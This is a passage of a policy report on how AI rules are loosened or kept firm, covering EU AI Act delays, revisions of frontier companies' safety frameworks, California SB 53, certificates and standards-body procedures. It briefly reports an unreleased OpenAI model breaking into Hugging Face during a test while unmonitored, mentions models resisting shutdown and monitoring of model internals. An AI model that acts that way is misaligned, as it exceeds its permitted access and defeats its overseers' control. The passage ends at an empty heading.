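The delay had a much larger effect on the law itself. In late 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The original proposal, as summarised in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), would have applied the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. It also set final dates, 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, when the rules would apply even if the standards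 were not ready. The start of these rules would therefore have depended partly on the speed of a committee on which the assessed parties were the largest group. Delay there could have postponed their own obligations until the final dates.

In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for fixed dates instead, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, includes them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

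| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation gives late standards as a main reason for the delay, together with the slow appointment of national authorities. A later date is one of the six forms of loosening. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The 16 extra months therefore allow more products to qualify for this exemption. AI companies update their software often, so some products should lose the exemption, but the clause also gives companies a reason to argue that an update is not significant.

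The Omnibus changed other rules too. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to support staff learning, without guaranteeing any level. The definition of a "safety component", which decides whether some products count as high-risk, now depends partly on the provider's declared purpose, though a part whose failure endangers people still qualifies. The Omnibus also made the law stricter by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Elected legislators made all these changes in public, unlike a change of date in a committee, even if the same companies lobbied for some of the changes.

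CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, more than three years after its request for standards. The consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts had worked on the text from the start, welcomed it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* as a stronger safeguard against unsafe and misleading AI. The cybersecurity standard was still unpublished at the start of December 2026, with a target date of January 2027. One year remains for the other subjects in the request before the rules for listed uses apply.

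### Capture or too few people

One reason to suspect capture is that companies facing a new obligation can gain from a late standard if the law waits for it. Some interviewees suspected that large companies slowed JTC 21 on purpose to keep the work at ISO. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management standard for more than a year. The companies lost the argument over the text, but the dispute contributed to a delay that later became a reason for postponing the law.

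Most of this also has simpler explanations. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect, and amended it in 2025, so the committee spent its first years working from a text that was still changing. It also had to write tests for fundamental rights, which no harmonised standard had done. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and few of them draft text. These conditions would have made the committee late even if every company on it wanted to finish. A company may also have backed ISO/IEC 42001 because it sells in many countries and wants one set of procedures for all of them.

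The first step of Carpenter and Moss's test is unusually easy here because the Act states what the public interest requires, a benchmark that most cases lack. By that benchmark, the companies lost the best-documented dispute over content. The only evidence that anyone intended the delay is anonymous suspicion, so a lack of time and people better explains why the standards are late. Nobody has shown that EN 18286 is weaker than the Act demands.

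A shortage of people makes capture easier, since a company can offer an overworked committee a finished draft. The comments on successive drafts would show whether a few companies had been stalling or the committee had too few people. Companies that were stalling would have reopened settled points, whereas an overworked committee would have left many comments unanswered, whoever sent them. CEN and CENELEC hold those records and could let an independent researcher read them without publishing any names.

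The Commission also has the power to write the details itself, as "common specifications", instead of leaving them to a standards committee. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards failed its assessment. It would need many more technical staff than the dozen officials who reviewed the drafts, and most people with the necessary skills work for the companies.

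### The code of practice and the American approach

The EU tried another method for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The Act treats these models separately from high-risk systems and provides for a code of practice to explain how developers can meet their duties. Independent experts chaired the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. The chairs also held workshops with model developers that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the drafting process at least as friendly to industry as the standards process.

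The chairs issued a first draft in November 2024, a third in March 2025 and the final code that July. The third draft removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. Civil society groups protested, but the final list still had only four entries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The critics did win a requirement that developers also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But developers decide which of those risks matter, so they gained more from the change than the critics did.

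OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code of practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing helps a company show that it meets the AI Act, but the European Union's 2026 regulation confirms that a code gives no presumption of conformity. Signing therefore brings a smaller legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

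The code took about eight months from first draft to final text, compared with more than three years for EN 18286. That speed matters a great deal for models that change several times a year. The chairs could move quickly because they wrote the text themselves and did not need the votes of some thirty national bodies. For the same reason, it mattered more who had private access to them. A summary of each workshop with developers, listing the changes they requested, would have answered much of the criticism and taken little time.

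In the United States, NIST's staff wrote the main federal guidance on AI risk after public comment, and companies follow it voluntarily. In 2025 NIST also began writing "zero drafts", early texts for standards bodies, so that a committee does not have to start from a company's internal policy. Companies have more difficulty outnumbering the drafters when an agency writes the guidance, but senior officials can redirect the agency's work more easily than a committee's. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government, without needing any committee's approval.

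## Revising company safety frameworks and private certificates

The developers of the strongest AI models write the most detailed public rules for them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, the evaluation non-profit that first proposed such frameworks, counts twelve developers that have one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

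The company that writes a safety framework also runs most of the tests, judges whether a model has reached a level of concern, and revises the framework. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a group of trustees. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before the company releases a model widely, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies.

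Companies write their own safety frameworks, so there is no outside rule-maker to capture. They can still loosen these frameworks, and the changes are easier to trace than those made in a committee. Anthropic, for example, keeps old versions of its framework online and publishes marked-up comparisons for most changes.

### What changed between editions

The table lists the changes that matter most for strictness, judged against the previous edition of the same framework.

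| Edition | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months | Looser |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Persuasion falls outside the framework | Looser |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Hardly any mention of misaligned models | Safeguards against them before some large-scale internal use | Stricter |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security must stop all but the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | Sophisticated insiders and state-backed insiders are both out of scope | Looser |
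| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | No category for manipulation | Adds harmful manipulation | Stricter |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Looser promise, stricter reporting |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Lower security level for misuse risks | Adds protection against insiders and well-funded groups | Stricter |
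| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Unclear whether steady progress could meet the AI research threshold | Steady progress does not meet it | Narrower |

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly made the text of its safety framework stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis by Frontier Risk, welcomes the latest revision but calls its new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement. The framework can therefore require more of the company without outsiders being able to confirm that the company does more.

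### Changing a rule after missing it

In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit. The next edition of its safety framework doubled the interval to six months. The company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) says the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality testing. The page also discloses that tests in one area had not been designed to show the sixfold safety buffer, or margin between the tested model and a dangerous one, that the first edition mentioned. The new edition removed the number because Anthropic did not think anyone could yet calculate such a buffer with confidence.

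Both explanations are believable, and Anthropic reported the lapses itself. But Anthropic did not need another three months because it ran three days late, and in both cases it changed the rule instead of its practice. The same edition also added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, so it did not only loosen the framework.

The May 2025 change to insider threats is harder to defend because of its timing. Anthropic amended a footnote on 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the affected security standard. It argued that the standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from getting a model without its safety filters, and that a trick for bypassing the filters was a more likely route than theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. Anthropic overlooked that a thief could publish the stolen copy, which would remove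 the filters for everyone at once. Outsiders had no chance to raise this before the release, and there is no public record of whether Anthropic's security would have met the old wording.

The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a partial remedy. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and commits to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to a no-weakening rule, but it covers only the roadmap, and Anthropic can still change the policy itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports an encouraging early result: the company built an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters, intended to match the combined abilities of outside bounty hunters, nearly three months ahead of its target.

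### One risk, dropped and added

OpenAI treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk in its 2023 framework, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it passes five tests, including that the harm be severe and that it be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that persuasion did not pass the tests.

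The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's case for no longer tracking persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but did not think that excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also asked OpenAI's model o3, and its answer recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the meantime, Google had signed the EU's code of practice, which covers harmful manipulation. The timing suggests that the code had some influence, though Google may already have been planning the change.

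OpenAI also signed the European code, and so had to address manipulation again. It wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under the code and California law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but calls the company's approach to it exploratory. It sets levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. An outside rule therefore restored the category but not a threshold that could delay a release.

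### The promise to stop and the clauses about rivals

Until 2026, Anthropic's central promise was unconditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following" the second set of measures on its own.

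Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, gave the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, and it valued the new reports, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, describes the original purpose of these policies as creating "forcing functions", so that a company which wanted to train its next model had to finish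 the safety work first. A company is under less pressure to finish that work if it can miss a goal and then explain the miss in a report.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

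The last condition is weaker than it sounds. If three developers have safeguards that score 90, 80 and 40 on an invented scale, and the first two both adopt OpenAI's clause, the condition lets each of them drop to 41, just above the third. The other conditions might prevent that, but each company judges for itself whether it has met them.

Anthropic's clauses mostly tighten its standards. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it does. These clauses don't require delay when the company lacks a significant lead and some of its competitors can't show strong safety measures, which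 is probably the usual situation. When Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others are just as dangerous, its board and trustees must both approve the decision, and it must publish an analysis of its competitors. This is a better safeguard than OpenAI's because it involves people who do not run the company.

Google DeepMind has a milder version. According to ConductAtlas, the company acknowledges that its security measures have their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

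### Two thresholds reached in 2026

Companies can easily follow their safety frameworks while their models are weak. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reached thresholds they had written months or years earlier.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company had not specified what safeguards such a model would need, and its rule was to "halt further development" until it did.

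On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

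OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release and putting its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra workloads stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems, while some training that met the new requirements continued. Detectors now monitor the internal activity of OpenAI's strongest models while they train with tools, which takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the workloads being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical and set out the safeguards it required. OpenAI has since released the model.

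The rule had some effect, since OpenAI would not have given up weeks of training and a fifth of its monitored computing for show. But OpenAI settled the Critical safeguards within a month, when it already had a model that needed them. It could also decide for itself whether the partial pause counted as halting development. The company has promised to revise the framework to reflect what it learned. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

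Anthropic's case depended on how its policy defines the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company considers the threshold met if AI capabilities progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a large part of the doubling. In the policy's example, effective computing normally grows ninefold in a year, so a year at double the rate brings 81-fold growth, equal to two normal years.

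Anthropic has revised the threshold's wording twice since February 2026, the first time mainly to distinguish faster progress from more productive researchers. The July edition addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI help brought it back up to the old pace. Anthropic decided that this doubling does not count, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that fewer situations qualify.

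The July edition took effect a week before the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered. The public version of that report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The measurement was so close to the threshold that small choices of definition decide whether it was crossed.

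On 10 November Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement.

This is a rare real-world case for the re-scoring method. Under the 2025 edition, a comparable finding would have required Anthropic to put matching safeguards in place before it trained or deployed further. Under the current edition, it triggers a list of projects, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development, and an outside review if the company redacts too much of its risk report. Neither requires a pause. Anthropic nevertheless announced on 30 November that it would delay its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive said he might extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,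 2026). The company therefore behaved much as the old text would have required, but it can now stop doing so without breaking a rule.

### Outside reviews and scores

METR's review shows what a well-placed outsider can add. METR saw unpublished data, disagreed publicly and identified the key figure. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they affected the findings. Under the policy, reviewers may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trustees must approve the choice of reviewer. METR does have a non-financial stake, because it invented this type of policy and presumably wants it to succeed.

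Other outsiders see only the published text. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's 2025 edition as clearly better than the old one, especially on misaligned models, but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

Some groups turn such judgements into scores. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management and gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 and Google DeepMind 20. It marked Anthropic down partly for the change to insider threats. That summer the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group whose largest donor is the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, asked a panel of experts to grade the companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Both groups want stricter regulation, so low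 marks are to be expected, and the order of the companies is more informative.

Stanford CRFM's transparency index scores only what companies disclose. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report* from December 2025, OpenAI earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. A company could do well on such an index while loosening its safety framework, provided that it did so openly.

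These scores cannot replace a comparison of the editions of a framework. A rating may fall from one year to the next because the framework became weaker, the marker became stricter or the questions changed, so a reader would need the scorers to mark both editions with the same questions.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's *SB 53* has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. After a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification (Mayer Brown, 2025), but the law does not define "material" (DLA Piper, 2025). The law also forbids materially false statements about complying with a framework.

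The law requires companies to disclose changes to their safety frameworks but does not limit whether those changes loosen or tighten them. A company that doubles its testing interval complies by disclosing the change and giving a reason. It may do so after the change has taken effect, and nobody has to invite comments beforehand.

The duty to comply also puts developers that promise more at greater risk of breaking the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by separating their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law and keeps the *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the rule about halting development, as a statement of its own practice. Anthropic also addresses the state's requirements in separate compliance documents. If regulators accept the division, either company could probably weaken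 its better-known framework without having to justify the change to California, though both have published reasons for their major changes.

In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply unless a judge or Congress sets the law aside. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation and lists the voluntary steps the company has taken towards them.

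### Certificates, insurers and shared benchmarks

Some standards for AI companies fall between a company's own framework and an official one. OpenAI, for example, says its legal framework was influenced by ISO/IEC 42001 and by feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who revises it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
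| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company seeking it | National standards bodies | Review within five years of the 2023 edition, then up to 12 years apart |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Member companies | The Forum and its members | No fixed interval |
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents tied to insurance | The company seeking a certificate | AIUC, the start-up that arranges the cover | Every quarter |
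| AILuminate, a test of chatbot safety | Members of the consortium MLCommons | The consortium's working groups | No fixed interval |

The ISO certificate has the most established procedure but is probably the least informative about frontier models. An auditor checks that a company has a system for managing AI risks, which under this standard can mean risks to the company itself. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as merchants do under the payment card standard. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

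The Forum helps companies share methods that none would publish alone. But only developers belong to it, so its guidance is closer to a joint company framework than to a committee standard. If its members agreed to test less, no public-interest member would be there to object.

An insurer has better incentives in principle, because it pays when a certified product causes harm. However, this incentive applies only to losses the policy covers. An insurer that caps its payout at 50 million dollars has no financial reason to demand protection against a disaster costing 50 billion. It may also lose customers to a competitor with an easier audit. Revising the standard every quarter helps it keep up with new attacks, but also gives it frequent opportunities to relax the standard.

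Shared benchmarks have the same problem as the cigarette test, because developers can train a model on the questions. MLCommons keeps its official test prompts secret for this reason. It also grades each chatbot partly by comparison with reference models, so changing the reference models can change a grade even if the chatbot and the prompts stay the same. Anyone comparing grades across versions of the benchmark needs to know which reference models each version used.

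## Setting rules inside the standards body

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its board agrees, but a standards body can make its standards harder to loosen by adopting procedural rules. The best time to adopt them is before the first edition, when nobody yet knows which companies they will hurt.

### Balance rules and the arithmetic of blocking

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits standards bodies in the United States, and its Essential Requirements contain the best-known balance rule. No interest category should hold more than a third of the committee on a safety standard, or a majority on any other standard. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces the idea to 1898, when an international association for testing materials decided to divide its committees almost equally between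 producers and consumers. Standards bodies at the time could not force anyone to follow their standards, so they needed both producers and consumers to accept them.

Under the ANSI rule, a body that exceeds the one-third limit must try to recruit other members, but it does not have to stop work. Since the 1980s, ANSI has waited for an affected party to complain before testing whether one interest dominates a committee. In February 2026, ANSI (2026) confirmed that the 2025 edition of the requirements still applied unchanged. In its 2019 guidance to national bodies, ISO forbids quotas because technical sectors differ too much for one rule, but it still asks for safeguards against dominance.

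The best evidence of what happens without a cap comes from a 1980 meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, where members voted on whether the American electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and expenses. Group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld its victory over the largest steel conduit producer.

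That lawsuit depended on a competitor that had lost sales. If every AI developer wanted a standard loosened in the same way, no competitor would have a reason to sue, so an AI standards body needs its own protection against packed votes.

A cap of one-third of the seats keeps any one category from blocking a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority. On a committee of 11, a proposal needs 8 votes, so any 4 members can block it, but a strict cap allows each category only 3 seats. On a committee of 12, a proposal still needs 8 votes, so blocking it takes 5 members, and the cap allows each category 4. Rounding the cap on an 11-member committee up from 3.67 to 4, as the home builders' agreement with the Code Council did, gives a category a veto wherever the two-thirds rule applies.

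One absence has the same effect. If one member of the 12-seat committee misses the vote and 4 vote against, only 7 can vote in favor, which is too few whether the body counts all seats or only the votes cast. Volunteers probably miss more meetings than people whose employers pay them to attend. Collecting votes in writing after the meeting solves most of this problem and takes almost no extra work.

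The cap fails completely if related interests count as separate categories. The committee below is invented.

| Category | Seats out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Model developers | 3 |
| Cloud providers | 3 |
| Assessors whom developers pay | 2 |
| Public-interest members | 2 |
| Universities | 1 |
| Regulators | 1 |

The first three categories together have 8 votes, enough to pass a looser edition on their own. The committee is still formally balanced, because no category exceeds 4 seats. Cloud providers earn money from developers, and some, such as Google, build frontier models themselves. Assessors depend on developers for their fees. ANSI's list of possible categories makes such a split easy, because it includes manufacturers, testing laboratories and trade associations separately.

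A better rule would set a single cap on voting seats for everyone who faces assessment or earns a substantial part of their income from those who do. With 4 seats out of 12, this group could neither pass nor block a proposal alone. Some knowledgeable people would lose their votes, but they could still speak and draft. The body also needs a limit per employer. The IETF has no balance rule for its working groups, but it draws its ten-person nominating committee by lot and allows at most two members from any one organisation.

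According to ANSI's own guidance, a balanced committee can still be dominated. A cap on votes does not limit who writes the first draft.

### Public seats and a third party at the table

A cap also doesn't determine who fills the remaining seats. Members who want to prevent loosening need only a blocking minority, which is 5 public-interest seats on a 12-seat committee with a two-thirds rule. The Code Council's minimums for government regulators on its 2030 committees, 25 and 20 percent, would fall short of that.

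In 1991 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the best-known argument for giving outsiders real power. Regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating than by fighting over every breach, but close cooperation also allows capture to develop. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a public interest group that would see all the regulator's information, join the negotiations and have the same right to go to court as the regulator. The group could then act if the regulator went soft on a company. Because the group might itself be captured, or might be so zealous that it wrecked sensible bargains, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

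The argument for funding public members is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence for it in standards work. Nobody appears to have compared similar standards written with and without funded public members. The European organisations that receive public money for this work believe they improve the text, but they have no vote. The Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, regularly pays for people from developing countries to take part, which shows only that such funding is practical. Wei and colleagues suggest funding independent of industry as the remedy for company influence over private standards bodies.

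Paying public-interest members is the most expensive safeguard, because useful members need funding for travel and for the time to read drafts and run tests. A standards body can also easily undermine it by giving the seat to a friendly group or stretching the category, as when a Disney employee filled the consumer seat on an energy code subcommittee. Letting outside groups nominate candidates and object to appointments would make this harder.

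### Disclosing interests and answering comments

These limits work only if the standards body knows who pays its members. It can ask members to list their employers, clients and funders on a form, which costs almost nothing. Consultants can undermine this disclosure by refusing to name their clients, so members who don't name theirs should be allowed to comment but not to vote.

Disclosure should also lead to recusal, including from informal decisions. In one case, the chair and vice-chair of a boiler safety subcommittee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers worked for companies tied to the market leader in boiler safety devices. They issued a statement on the society's letterhead casting doubt on the type of device that a competitor, Hydrolevel, sold, and the leader's employees passed it to potential customers. As Baron and colleagues recount, the U.S. Supreme Court held the society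 itself liable in 1982 and upheld triple damages. Committee officers should therefore not answer official questions that affect their employer or its rivals, even when their answer doesn't change the text of the standard.

American law gives standards bodies another reason to adopt such rules. Since 2004, a body whose procedures include openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus has been able to qualify for protection from triple damages in antitrust cases, though the law does not define balance.

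If the standards body publishes comments and its reasons for each decision, outsiders can see who asked for a change and check whether anyone answered the objections. The main drawback is the staff time this takes, which the body can reduce by limiting the number of entries per organisation and answering similar objections together. A committee can still evade the rule by writing polite replies that change nothing. Alexander Love studied 854 American federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

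### Who should supply the evidence

Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies flood regulators with technical information, so their comments should be full of evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this on responses to 40 requests for comment about AI from ten US federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates and submissions of less than two pages, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

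They then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter cites at equal length. A business comment of typical length cites about four.

| Commenter | All sources, relative to a business | Research articles, relative to a business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | 8.2 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 1.1 times (no clear difference) |
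| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Companies, then, are not overwhelming AI regulators with citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not seem to be a means of information capture. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to their associations.

The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, as the food industry has done in public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between the groups. About 56 percent of the commenters they examined cited their own organisation's work, and 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Of those 38, thirteen were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. The researchers write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often,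 but their figures contradict this. Universities' own work made up 40 percent of the research articles they cited, compared with 16 percent for businesses.

The study measured only what commenters cited, so it cannot show whether any of that evidence changed a rule. Counting citations also misses the evidence that matters most in AI, developers' unpublished test results, which a comment may include without a reference or leave out entirely. Selectively omitting those results would help a company more than citing many sources, and a citation count would not reveal the omission.

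This suggests that a standards body should seek different evidence from different commenters. Universities and civil society groups already do better than companies at bringing in published research, so the body should invite them to do so while the committee is still choosing its test methods. It should ask developers for information only they have, such as test results, incident records and the actual cost of compliance. A developer that wants to relax a requirement it says is too expensive or ineffective should have to submit the data behind the claim. Every commenter, including charities, should mark which sources are its own work.

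### Scope and appeals

Fixing the scope before drafting begins helps prevent late reinterpretations like the one that undid part of the 2024 energy code's negotiated package. However, a new risk may then have to wait for the next edition. That delay could be serious in AI, so the body might let a two-thirds vote add a subject during a revision but let nobody remove one.

The easiest way around the rule is to write a narrow scope at the start. ISO's rules make it easier to narrow a scope in a revision than to widen it. An AI standards body should make narrowing harder than widening, or at least set the same threshold for both.

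Appeals also need limits. A short deadline, a single hearing and a reviewer with no position on the text would have shortened the IETF's encryption dispute and probably produced a better answer. The reviewer should be able to send a clause back to the committee but not rewrite it. A reviewer who considers only procedure may leave an obvious technical mistake in the text, so the reviewer should also check whether the committee answered each substantive objection.

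A losing party can evade the limits by presenting its objection as a question of scope, or by stalling earlier in the process. Wei and colleagues give a company that repeatedly stalls a standards committee as an example of procedural obstruction, but propose only more research as a remedy. Deadlines seem a sensible way to prevent stalling, though that is a guess.

### A rule against weakening

American law on appliance efficiency contains a rule against weakening standards that has faced many kinds of pressure. Congress began in 1975 with mandatory labels and voluntary efficiency targets, then in 1978 told the Department of Energy to set mandatory standards. By 1983 the department had missed several deadlines and decided that nine types of appliance needed no standard. A court rejected its reasoning in 1985.

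Two years later, Congress enacted a compromise that an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had negotiated with the assessed parties, the appliance makers. The law itself set the first standards and a timetable for reviewing them. It also provided that the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that raises a product's permitted energy use or lowers its required efficiency.

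The rule's main test concerned central air conditioners. Their efficiency rating, SEER, compares the cooling a unit provides over a season with the electricity it uses. In January 2001 the department published a standard raising the minimum rating from 10 to 13 for units made from 2006. A new administration then delayed the standard twice without inviting comments. In May 2002 the department replaced it with a minimum of 12, the figure the manufacturers' trade association had asked for.

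A unit rated 12 uses about 17 percent less electricity for the same cooling than one rated 10, but 8 percent more than one rated 13. So the new rule was stricter than the standard in force and looser than the one already published. The department argued that the law protected a standard only after its effective date had passed and the department had finished reconsidering it.

The environmental group, consumer organisations and ten states challenged the change and won. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that protection begins when the department publishes a standard. The court pointed out that the department controlled both of its proposed triggers and could escape the rule forever by suspending dates or starting new reconsiderations. The department objected that a company facing an excessively strict standard could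 then only sue, and the court answered that Congress had intended this.

The case also supports part of Ayres and Braithwaite's argument. The group that took part in the 1987 negotiations had the right to sue, and it did so when the regulator sided with the manufacturers.

### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

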